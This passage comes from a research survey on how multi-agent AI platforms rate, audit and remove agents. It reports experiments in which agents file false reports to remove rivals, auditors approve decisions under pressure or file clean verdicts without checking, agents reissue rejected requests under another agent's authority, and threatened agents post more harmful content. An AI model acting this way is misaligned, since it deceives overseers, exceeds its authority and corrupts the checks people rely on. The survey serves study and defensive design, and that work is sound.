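The extra measures made almost no difference. Choosing resources for each task made the largest difference, but the formula for that choice uses the task's value, its estimated chance of success and the cost, not the agent's reputation. This gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback from reviews.

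The fall to 8.66 may not be evidence for making agents earn their permissions, because an agent stuck at the middle level couldn't do tasks that needed more authority. When Su gave the agent full permissions instead, value per unit of cost was 5% higher than when it had to earn them. This measure leaves out the harm an agent could do with full permissions, and limiting that harm is the reason for making it earn them.

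Su also ran 240 trials with two real models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Telling the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. Sending the more valuable tasks to Kimi, with more computation, a check and a second attempt, raised success from 90% to 100% at nearly five times the cost. This policy assigned tasks by value, and no agent gained or lost work because of an earlier review. Su did not test the full system, in which review results determine an agent's resources and permissions, with real models.

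### Rating 5,000 agents without assigning them work

Chard and colleagues ran what they call a case study of agents in production. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10% averaged below 0.35. Most of the low ratings were for lazy or self-promoting comments, and few were for attacks. Claude Sonnet rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its ratings correlated with Gemma's at 0.85.

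The ratings barely correlated with upvotes or with karma, Moltbook's own score. A platform that chose agents by karma would therefore favor popular agents, which were no better than the rest by these ratings.

This study measured only ratings. Nobody used them to assign tasks, and the agents had no reason to change their behavior. The study also doesn't show that an agent's past ratings predict the quality of its future work. The researchers could have checked this with their data by testing whether the ratings of two of an agent's comments predicted the rating of the third.

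### What the assigner needs

Reviews can improve the next assignment only if whoever assigns the work reads the score. DRF does this automatically, but a customer or a buying agent may look at something else, as posters in the Diagon market did when they favoured partners built on their own model. Agents that search Cairn by describing their task will also tend to miss bad reviews. When Chard and colleagues tested this search on 218 tools and data sources, it put the right entry in the top five 34% of the time if the entry's ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% for other entries.

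The score also has to predict how the agent will do on the next task. A score based on few reviews may not do this, even when the reviewer is always right and blames the right agent. If agent A passes 90% of its reviews on average and agent B passes 80%, A will have the better record only about 62% of the time after ten reviews each, and about 97% of the time after a hundred. Even with many reviews, a score earned on easy tasks may be a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

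Review results can send the next task to a better agent only if the pool has one that isn't already busy. DRF solved 84.3% of the programming problems with a pool of six agents and 92.9% with a pool of 18. Lou and colleagues attribute the improvement to having more good agents to choose from.

Review results can change the assigner's next choices only if they arrive before it makes them. Su's simulated agent was reviewed every 100 tasks. With η at 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.80, an agent that started with a score of 0.90 and broke down just after a review would do another 200 tasks before its score fell below the cut-off. If the platform reviewed every task, the agent would do only two more. Using old copies of a score adds further delay, so Chard and colleagues advise agents to look up the current score each time they use it.

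New agents need trial tasks, or the assigner will only choose among agents it already knows. Cairn's cut-off rule requires a minimum amount of evidence, which a new agent can't have. The upper-confidence-bound rule gives every new account at least one task, so an operator with a hundred accounts gets at least a hundred trials. Trials are safer on small jobs, or on jobs that a proven agent does at the same time. Otherwise they can raise the platform's fault rate from 10% to 11.5%, for example, if 5% of tasks go to newcomers that fail 40% of the time and the rest go to proven agents that fail 10% of the time.

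## Can a fault be traced to the right agent, and is the reviewer reliable?

When several agents work on a job, one agent's score can drop because of another's mistake. Suppose a customer asks for a table of three suppliers' current prices. A planner splits the job into tasks but forgets to tell the researcher that the prices must be current. The researcher finds prices from 2023 and notes the year. The writer copies the prices into a table but leaves out the year. The checker compares the table with the researcher's notes and approves it because the numbers match. When the customer rejects the table, the checker could be blamed for the planner's and writer's mistakes because its approval is the last entry in the log.

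A platform that blames the last agent to handle a job will misjudge its checkers. Suppose one planner makes mistakes on 20% of jobs and another on 5%, and every checker catches half of them. Checkers who work with the first planner will approve faulty work on 10% of jobs, and those who work with the second will do so on 2.5%. The platform would move work away from the first group of checkers, although both groups are equally good, and the first planner would keep making mistakes at the same rate.

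*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a small early error goes unnoticed and corrupts later decisions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore looks for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, with later agents continuing from the corrected version. In the price job, that step is the planner's instruction. A better check would also have saved the job, but the check came after the instruction.

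*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the step at which failure becomes inevitable. The checker could have sent the table back at any time before approving it, so the checker is at fault under this definition. An operator who wants to prevent a repeat can fix both steps, but a platform that lowers one agent's score has to choose a definition.

### What the log has to contain

The five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for a defensible audit show how the evidence in this case could fall short.

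| Condition | What an auditor needs | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Enough detail to reconstruct each action | The researcher's search query and its results |
| Coverage of the whole run | Retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs | An earlier version of the table that the checker rejected |
| Checkable policy | Every fact needed to apply the rule | Whether the checker read the customer's request, as the rules require |
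| Attributed responsibility | The chain of agents behind each action | The planner's instruction that led to the search |
| Intact evidence | Protection against later changes | Proof that nobody added "current" to the instruction after the complaint |

Logs can be protected against later changes to different degrees. An append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry also depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. None of these methods helps if an agent's original entry is false. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

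Even an intact log may leave out what each agent relied on. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) notes that attribution is difficult when logs keep the messages between agents but not how information flowed from one decision to the next. It proposes building traceability into the way agents generate text, so that auditors have less to infer afterwards.

### What fuller records add

Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measured how much such links help. They built 975 pairs of tasks around three protocols, or sets of rules for how agents find each other and exchange messages. For each protocol, they defined 13 kinds of misuse and wrote five scenarios per kind in each of five fields, including finance and healthcare. A language model helped draft the tasks, and the researchers then checked their structure and plausibility, with human review of a sample.

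Each pair has a harmless version and a malicious one, in which a legitimate participant misuses something it normally controls, such as its own profile. The task, the other agents and their tools stay the same. In one finance task, a coordinating agent has to find out whether a vendor's request to change its bank account has been approved. The official service reports that approval is pending. In the malicious version, an unsuitable service advertises itself as the right source and reports that the change has been approved. The payment agent applies its rule correctly to this answer and prepares the wrong account. A reviewer who saw only the last step would blame the payment agent.

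For each harmful run, the researchers gave the same model two sets of records and asked it to name the culprits. One set came from the protocol's ordinary logs. The other also linked the choice of each agent to the messages that agents received, what they did with them and the results. With the second set, the average F1 score rose from 29.7% to 95.5%. It rose from 20% to 100% for A2A, from 0% to 93.9% for ANP and from 69% to 92.6% for BCS. The agents ran on MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, none of which is among today's strongest models.

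In completed A2A cases, the share of incidents the auditor detected rose from 0.85 to 1.00. If those cases are comparable to the ones used to calculate A2A's F1 score, the auditor could usually tell from A2A's ordinary logs that something had gone wrong, but could seldom tell which agent had caused it.

The attribution scores come only from runs that ended in harm, so they don't measure how often the auditor would accuse an agent after a harmless run. Because the culprits were planted, the tests also don't show how the auditor would divide blame when several agents made honest mistakes, as in the price job.

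Audits that begin only after a failed job also miss the faults that later agents catch. On ANP, misleading content reached the next agent in 89% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, but changed the outcome in only 7% to 19% of those runs. An agent can therefore have a good record because later agents catch its faults.

### From an audit to a repair

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, used audit findings to repair the system. They simulated five company workflows in which agents can each act reasonably but together break a company rule. In one, several customer-service agents give the same customer credits that are within their individual limits but together exceed a $40 cap.

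The researchers selected 100 recorded runs, 20 from each workflow. The failure that the workflow was designed to test had occurred in 44 of them. The auditor, a language-model agent, could read the messages, actions and company policies, but not the program code or the expected answers. It had to identify the interaction where the problem arose, quote the evidence and propose a repair.

| Auditor | Target failures found, out of 44 | Other runs flagged, out of 56 |
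|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 22 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a short prompt and no audit tools | 43 | 42 |

The flags in the last column may be correct, because those runs could contain other faults. In one of them, an escalation agent kept writing to a customer after handing the case to the billing agent. The system put the billing agent's name on the message and recorded a missed target and a manager's warning against the billing agent. A reputation system that used this record would have punished the wrong agent.

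Ma and colleagues closely read four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 37 extra findings and judged all four to be real problems. GPT-5 mini, an older and weaker model, judged that the evidence supported all 37. But the researchers had picked the four partly because they were easy to trace, and nobody had independently established which of the 56 runs were free of faults, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

Grok missed failures because it issued commands to inspect the records but filed clean verdicts before the results arrived. It cleared 72 runs, 26 of which contained the target failure, and a count of completed audits would not have shown the problem.

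The detailed instructions made findings much easier to check. With them, a program could match the evidence for 80 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 81 findings to steps in the log, compared with 42 of 87 under the short prompt.

For each workflow, a repair agent then changed the workflow's controls based on one audit finding. It was not allowed to change the models, the task or the scoring. A separate agent reviewed the changes and could send them back. The researchers ran the repaired workflow on 20 new cases.

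| Original failure | Repair | Failures in 20 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Credits exceeded the shared cap | Check each credit against the customer's total for the quarter | 0 |
| An incident report repeated a colleague's false claim | Check the claim against evidence before recording it | 0 |
| An email presented an unapproved discount as approved | Strengthen the check before sending | 3 |
| An employee received restricted information | Attach the employee's permissions to each request | 0 |
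| A contract went to a reviewer without access to the relevant policy | Require a substantive legal review before signing | 0 |

The workflows changed because the repair agent changed the software around the models. No agent lost money, work or reputation. This is the clearest example so far of audits changing behavior through repair.

The 44 failures before the repair and the 3 after it aren't comparable, however, because the researchers had chosen the original runs to include many failures. The new runs also all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which exceeded the credit cap in 2 of its 6 runs in the main experiment, compared with 47 of 60 for all ten models together. A fair comparison would run the repaired and unrepaired workflows on the same cases with the same model, and Ma and colleagues don't report one.

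The credit repair probably still worked. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the cap in only 15% of runs without the repair, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs would be about 4% if the repair had no effect. Payment records also show whether a run exceeded the cap, so this result doesn't depend on a language-model judge. The incident-report result is weaker evidence that a repair works, because GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, never repeated the false claim in 12 runs without the repair.

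The auditor examined the 100 new runs and filed 30 findings beyond the original failures. The researchers classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven. In the credit workflow, agents sometimes reissued a request under another agent's authority after the finance department had rejected it. The total stayed below the cap, but the rejection had no effect. In the incident workflow, the new check blocked some well-supported reports, though a version of the repair completed all 20 reports in a retest.

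Ma and colleagues' rule is to accept a repair only if the new runs show no unresolved material failure. By that rule, the credit and discount repairs apparently needed another round.

This kind of repair also depends on who controls the system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that a single organisation can reach every agent in its own system, but can no longer do so when other organisations' agents join. A marketplace can send an audit finding to an agent's operator and threaten to remove the agent, but it usually can't rewrite the agent.

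### What sways a reviewer

The incident workflow also shows how pressure can affect a reviewer. In 480 runs across ten models, an agent reviewed an incident after a colleague had wrongly blamed an outside vendor. The reviewer publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when the colleague was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance assessment.

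Reviewers mostly went wrong by not looking at the evidence. The reviewer blamed the vendor in 37 of the 42 runs where it opened no evidence, and in 2 of the other 438. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that the vice-president's power mattered more than the title, but it was too small to settle the question.

A worker's explanation can also change an auditor's verdict. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an undated blog post, describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases, in which each worker had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The auditor first gave a private verdict, and in most cases the worker could then respond before the auditor gave its final verdict. The post doesn't name the models.

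In 12% of cases, the auditor dropped its objection and approved the decision although the worker had added no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4%. When the worker couldn't respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases. If the true rate there had also been 12%, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no wrong approvals, so the worker's responses probably contributed to them.

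Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if the worker supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why the policy doesn't require it. In the price job, an argument from the writer that suppliers rarely change their prices would not show that these prices are current. The post concedes that a strict rule could also exclude sound reasoning about facts the auditor has already seen.

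### The case for independent reviewers, and the price

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both run on the same model and read the same records, they may miss nearly the same faults.

The two main studies in this section each used the same model to do the work and to judge it. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, the judge that assessed outcomes ran on the same model as the agents, and Liu, Gai and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may be correlated with the agents' errors. In *EAIR*, GPT-5.6 Sol was the main auditor, the judge and the model in the repaired workflows. Neither study measures how many faults this overlap hid. Ma and colleagues kept repair and review separate because earlier research had found that language models tend to favour their own outputs.

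Using a different model as the reviewer does not make a review independent if the worker's operator chooses the reviewer or controls what it reads. Strange Loop Canon argues that independence depends on the system around a reviewer, not on the model. The post cites a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in which environmental auditors reported less reliably when the firms they inspected selected and paid them. An agent platform could choose and pay reviewers itself, give them the original request and the full log, and record their first verdict before the worker responds.

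Thorough audits are expensive. Per run, GPT-5.6 Sol read an average of about 304,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and took just over seven minutes. At a hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens, the reading alone would cost about 90 cents. That might be worth paying to check a contract review, but not a job that pays a dollar.

Auditing a random tenth of jobs would cut the average cost to 9 cents per job, but the deterrence condition would then require a penalty ten times as large. Repair can work with far fewer audits, because one finding can be enough to fix a recurring fault. If a fault affects 20% of jobs and the auditor always recognises it, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding it.

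Simple programs can check every job more cheaply, but they work better for some rules than others. Adding up payments is enough to enforce the credit cap. In the workflow with restricted information, a search for exact planted text found only 32 of the 70 leaks the language-model judge identified, because agents often paraphrased what they disclosed. A search for telltale phrases found 64.

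## Does enforcement change which agents take part?

An agent that a platform wrongly removes loses everything it would have earned there, while one whose score is wrongly lowered loses some work and may earn the score back. But removal can lower a platform's fault rate without changing how any agent behaves, if it removes more bad agents than good ones. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested whether it does so when agents report each other.

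### Three platforms with good and bad agents

The researchers simulated three places where agents compete.

| Platform | What agents do each round | What they earn | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Post an advertisement for a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | 16 to 64 |
| Chatbot service | Answer the same request as a rival | A point for winning a vote of five simulated users | 16 to 64 |
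| Fishery | Take up to 100 fish each from a shared lake | The fish they catch | 4 to 20 |

Each platform's written rules were adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Any agent could report another and give a reason. An agent removed from the platform earned nothing more and couldn't come back. Runs lasted up to 15 rounds.

Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. They ran on versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model well behind today's strongest. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. The first was to train them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three platforms, because earlier research had found that such training makes models misbehave more generally. The good agents in those runs had similar training on good advice and secure code.

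Prompts defined the other three kinds of bad agent. The first was told to win at all costs, the second received a hint that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of rivals, and the third was told explicitly to file reports for this purpose. Combining the four kinds of bad agent with three platforms gave 12 settings.

### When every report leads to removal

In the simplest version, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. With the specially trained agents, this rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones on the social media and chatbot platforms. The bad agents broke more rules, but they also filed many false reports. Nobody had trained them to abuse a reporting system, but one wrote in its reasoning that it planned to report sellers of similar products "to eliminate competition".

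Agents lost nothing by filing false reports and could gain votes if a rival was removed. The rate of false reporting barely changed with the number of agents, even though this gain shrinks as the number grows. On the social media platform, 16 agents share at most 64 votes, or 4 each on average, and removing one agent raises the average to about 4.3. With 64 agents, removing one adds less than 0.02 votes to the average, so a calculating agent would file fewer false reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worthwhile whenever they are possible, or that these models can't adjust their strategy to the amount of competition.

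In the fishery, the same trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. The lake holds 3,000 fish and replaces at most 225 per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that takes 100 uses up almost half of the new fish, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. On the other two platforms, honest and dishonest rivals both compete for votes, so a selfish agent gains from the removal of either.

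This protection failed against agents with aggressive prompts. Even those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Four alternatives to immediate removal

The first alternative was to check each report. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report, and the platform removed the agent only if the checker found a clear violation. This did better than immediate removal in 11 of the 12 settings and about equally well in the other. But a false reporter could try again in the next round, giving the checker another chance to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly confirms 5% of false reports, an honest agent that receives 15 of them has a 54% chance of being removed.

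The next version removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. This quickly removes agents that constantly file false reports, but it can also remove honest agents, since both they and the checker make mistakes. If the checker rejects 10% of accurate reports, an honest agent that files ten has a 65% chance of being removed, and the risk is greatest for those that report most diligently.

Fines for false reports are milder, but they can also deter honest agents from reporting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a complaint costs 1, a victim whose complaint succeeds receives 3, and an agent whose complaint is false or invalid pays a further 2. If the fee is never refunded, a victim gains 2 by winning and loses 3 by losing, so a victim who complains comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success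 is above 60%. A bystander who reports misconduct loses the fee even if the complaint succeeds.

Ye and Steinhardt's last two versions keep a record of how reliable each agent's reports have been:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has confirmed. Under the symmetric rule, the penalty is the number of false reports. Under the escalating rule, the first false report adds k to the penalty, the second adds 2k, the third adds 3k, and so on. k is normally set to 3.

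A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When agents report a target, the platform adds up their reliability and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. An agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reliability of 3/6 = 0.50 under the symmetric rule. Under the escalating rule, the two false reports add 3 and 6 to the denominator, so its reliability is 3/13 = 0.23. The platform would need reports from two such agents to start a check under the symmetric rule and from three under the escalating rule. Under both rules, an agent that makes false reports loses influence but is not removed for them.

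The escalating rule is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among accurate ones. An agent that files its accurate reports first can make 100 false reports out of 300 under the symmetric rule without falling below its starting reliability, but only 9 under the escalating rule.

The same arithmetic eventually silences honest agents. An honest agent whose reports fail 5% of the time has a reliability of about 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200. A platform that ran for months would probably have to let old mistakes expire, but a 15-round simulation is unlikely to reveal that need.

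### No rule won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt scored each enforcement rule by how much faster it removed offenders than other agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. A rule that always removed offenders three times as fast as other agents would score 3.

| How the platform acts on reports | Settings where it came first | First or second | Lowest score | Highest score |
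|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every reported agent | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Also removes false reporters | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weighs reports, symmetric rule | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Weighs reports, escalating rule | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters ranked first most often, mainly against agents with prompts that encouraged abuse. But its result of 0.72 with the trained agents on the chatbot platform was the worst of all. The escalating rule ranked first or second in 11 of 12 settings and never did badly, which makes it the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. In 8 of the 12 settings, it also needed less checking than the version that checks every report.

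The exact ranking of the rules is less reliable. In a follow-up with half as many runs per setting, the escalating rule scored 3.40 with the trained agents on social media, up from 2.76 in the main experiment, and 3.13 with aggressive agents on the chatbot platform, down from 3.93. Many of the gaps between rules are no larger than these changes.

Some removals that counted as wrongful may also have been deserved. GPT-5 mini decided which agents had broken a rule. When the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judge the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared, it found that 13% on social media, 28% on the chatbot platform and 37% in the fishery had broken a rule. An agent removed before it had broken a rule also counted as innocent, even if it would have broken one in the next round.

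### Did the remaining agents behave better?

Ye and Steinhardt present enforcement as a way to shape agents' behaviour, but they mainly measure which agents get removed. They do not report, in the main results or the appendices, whether the agents that stayed broke fewer rules than they would have without enforcement.

Enforcement could lower a platform's fault rate even if no agent changed its behavior. Suppose that 50 agents get 10% of their tasks wrong, another 50 get 40% wrong, and all do equal amounts of work, so the platform's fault rate is 25%. If the platform removes 10 of the better agents and 30 of the worse ones, the rate falls to 20%. If it removes 30 of each, the rate stays at 25% and the platform has lost 60 agents.

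The score in the table doesn't show how large this improvement was. A rule that removes 3% of offenders and 1% of innocent agents can score as well as one that removes 60% of offenders and 20% of innocent agents, even though the first rule leaves almost all the offenders in place.

The experiment also gave agents little chance to learn from enforcement. They could see which agents the platform had banned, but not who had reported whom or which reports had failed the check, so an agent whose reliability had fallen had no direct way of knowing it. The printed prompts warn that breaking the rules may lead to suspension, but they don't mention any consequence for false reports. The suspension warning appeared in all five versions of how the platform handled reports, so comparing them can't show whether it deterred any agents. The trained bad agents often broke the rules despite the warning.

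A direct test would run the same agents with and without enforcement and compare how often each agent breaks a rule while it is still on the platform. It would also help to tell some of the agents why others had lost their places.

### Misconduct after a removal

One experiment, *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), reports what agents do after a penalty, although the platform removed only posts and let the agents stay. Language models chose internet memes to post in a simulated market and earned points based on upvotes. The prompt warned that the platform might remove harmful memes, and the platform was set to remove about 30% of them. In a tournament between ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after losing a post, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal.

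The agents that post the most harmful memes tend to lose the most posts, so they make up more of the rounds that follow a removal. This weakens the comparison behind Sakib and colleagues' conclusion that removal doesn't deter. The share of harmful choices ranged from 22% for the most careful models to 92% for the least careful. If every agent had kept to its own rate and lost 30% of its harmful posts, the overall share would have been about 60% after a removal and 44% otherwise. With the removal rates reported for each agent, the same calculation gives 50% and 45%, so the mix of agents may explain only a small part of the gap the researchers found. Comparing each agent's choices after a removal with its own choices in other rounds would show how much.

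A different threat clearly made agents behave worse. In separate runs, the researchers told agents that they had to reach an earnings target to stay in the market. All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average, even though harmful memes earned less on average than good harmless ones. Agents may also take risks they would otherwise avoid in markets such as Diagon, which removes its poorest agent every few rounds.

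### Slower ways to remove an agent

A platform could require a vote before removing an agent. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents ran a simulated fishery by proposing and voting on laws written as short programs. The study used eight models for the agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Before each vote, software tested the law and showed its effects.

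Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely approved it. When the preview of a law's effects named the member who would be expelled, only 1.6% of such laws passed. Rehm then put a single law to repeated votes and varied how its effects were presented. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Telling agents that removal required due process reduced support more than telling them that the removed agent would die.

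These agents were considering removal because the lake might not feed everyone, not because of misconduct, and they might be more willing to expel a cheat. Still, how well a vote protects an accused agent seems to depend heavily on what the ballot shows.

Wrongly restricting an agent does less harm if the restriction is temporary. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) uses a game in which two votes exclude a member for one round only. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes quarantine for malfunctioning agents in knowledge bases that agents maintain together. Quarantine limits an agent's influence until someone repairs it, while deliberate offenders face penalties that escalate towards permanent restriction. The paper gives only an informal argument that this would limit wrongful sanctions. The scheme depends on telling malfunctions from offences, and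 a dishonest operator has an incentive to claim that its agent malfunctioned.

A platform that receives only noisy complaints, like the one Yang and colleagues simulated, can also respond to weak evidence by lowering a rating slightly, but it can't partly remove an agent.

### When honest agents have reason to leave

The risk of wrongful removal can deter honest operators from joining a platform, because it lowers what they can expect to earn. With a discount factor β of 0.95, the future income of an honest agent that is never removed is worth 19 rounds of income. If the platform wrongly removes the agent with probability r = 5% each round, that falls to about 9. An operator who has to spend 15 rounds of income on building the agent would join if there were no risk of wrongful removal, but would stay away at the 5% rate.

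An agent with less to look forward to also has less to lose by cheating. If it earns π a round, the deterrence condition becomes

g ≤ (p − r) × βπ/(1 − β(1 − r))

When the gain from cheating is g = 10 and the detection rate is p = 0.2, the income needed to keep an agent honest rises from 2.6 to 6.8 a round. Wrongful removal can therefore drive away honest agents and tempt those that stay to cheat.

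The problem is worse when one mistake wipes out everything an agent has earned. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) models a scheme that pays participants a reward R only if they remain eligible through T periods. In each period, the platform audits a claim with probability a and wrongly rejects an audited honest claim with probability η. If q is the chance of otherwise remaining eligible for a period, and taking part costs k, an honest participant joins only if

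qᵀ(1 − aη)ᵀR ≥ k

Suppose there are 12 periods, the platform audits half of the claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones it audits, and only a rejected claim can make a participant ineligible. An honest participant then has a 74% chance of being paid. A reward of 100 is worth 74 to it, so it won't join if taking part costs 80. More frequent audits would catch more fraud but lower the value of the reward to honest participants. The model hasn't been compared with the behaviour of real participants or of AI agents.

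Too little enforcement can also drive participants away. *Agent Bazaar* simulates a used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers, some of them controlled by one fraudster.

In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), buyers made about 10 bids per step when the fraudster held three of the seller accounts and about 6 when it held nine. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, but buyers didn't consistently use the ratings to find them.

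Honest agents may also stay but stop making an effort. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) simulates providers that can invest in reliability and advertise whatever they like. When nobody checked the advertisements, almost all providers stopped investing within a few rounds, and average reliability fell to 55%. When exaggeration was unprofitable, reliability rose to about 92%. The providers follow a simple formula with invented values, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it on language models.

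### Letting agents choose whether to join

Ye and Steinhardt changed their populations only by removing agents, so their design did not allow honest agents to leave in protest or banned operators to return under new names. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without, but every agent had to join one of them.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) let buyers stay out of the market. Four buyers and four experts, all running on GPT-5.1, traded in a market that resembles car repair. Each buyer had a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A buyer received 10 if the treatment worked, minus the price, or 1.6 for staying out.

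In one-round markets with no rules against fraud, buyers almost always stayed out. Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff charged 7 on average for the expensive treatment and planned to bill for it while giving the cheap one, so a buyer who joined would have lost 2 on average. Buyers did join when experts were instructed to maximise the total payoff of both sides, because those experts set very low prices.

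All buyers also joined when experts were liable, which in this experiment meant that the software forced experts to solve the buyer's problem. Liability therefore brought in buyers by making the worst kind of fraud impossible, and the experiment doesn't show whether a fine would have been enough. A weaker rule, which made experts charge for the treatment they actually gave, brought in all the buyers when experts were given some instructions and no buyers when they were given others.

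When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers joined within a few rounds, even without liability. Experts that were not told to consider the buyer kept cheating. Letting buyers recognise experts they had dealt with before had no consistent effect. It reduced buyers' total income from 160 to 55 when experts were told to maximise their own payoff, well below the 102 buyers would have earned by staying out. It raised buyers' total income from 103 to 184 when experts had no stated goal.

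The experts in these markets couldn't leave, so the experiment doesn't show whether enforcement changes which experts stay. *EconAgentic in DePIN Markets* (2025) simulates networks whose members supply physical equipment. Its language-model agents decide whether a supplier should enter or leave, but they respond to revenue and market conditions and face no penalties. Adding a small risk of wrongful removal to such a simulation would show whether honest suppliers leave first. They might, because they have more future income to lose than suppliers that plan to cheat and move on.

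## What do working platforms show?

Agents on working platforms deal with real customers, and their operators can change or withdraw them at any time. Researchers can't control these conditions, but some platforms publish who rated whom and who paid whom. ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, is one source of such records. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep and anyone can read.

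### A public registry of agents and ratings

The ERC-8004 standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent's services. Its reputation registry stores ratings. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but by mid-May nobody had launched one on these blockchains.

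A rating contains a number, two labels chosen by the reviewer and an optional link to evidence. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts the owner has authorised to run it. The registry returns the average rating from whichever reviewers the buyer lists and has no official score, so each buyer has to decide which reviewers to trust.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

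| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
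| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers as Sybil identities when the first money in their accounts came from the same source. This catches one person who funds 80 accounts, but it could also flag genuine reviewers who withdrew money from the same exchange. The published rule excludes automated contracts as sources but doesn't mention exchanges. A cheat could also avoid being flagged by funding each account from a different source.

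The largest groups look automated. On BSC, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents. That is almost three quarters of all ratings on BSC, and almost three quarters of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a perfect 100 to ten agents. All but one then went silent.

Flagged ratings didn't always raise an agent's score. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BSC. Inflation on Ethereum was worst among agents with a valid file and a service, where it could mislead customers most. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents in that group, compared with 26% of all rated agents. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no link to a description at the end of the study, so it is hard to know what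 their reviewers were rating.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The researchers set four conditions that a score must meet before buyers can trust it when some reviewers are dishonest. The average rating in this registry meets none of them.

Ratings should be averaged together only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. In this registry, some reviewers give marks out of 100, some give marks out of 5, and others enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Scales can differ even among ratings with the same label. The 19 ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher.

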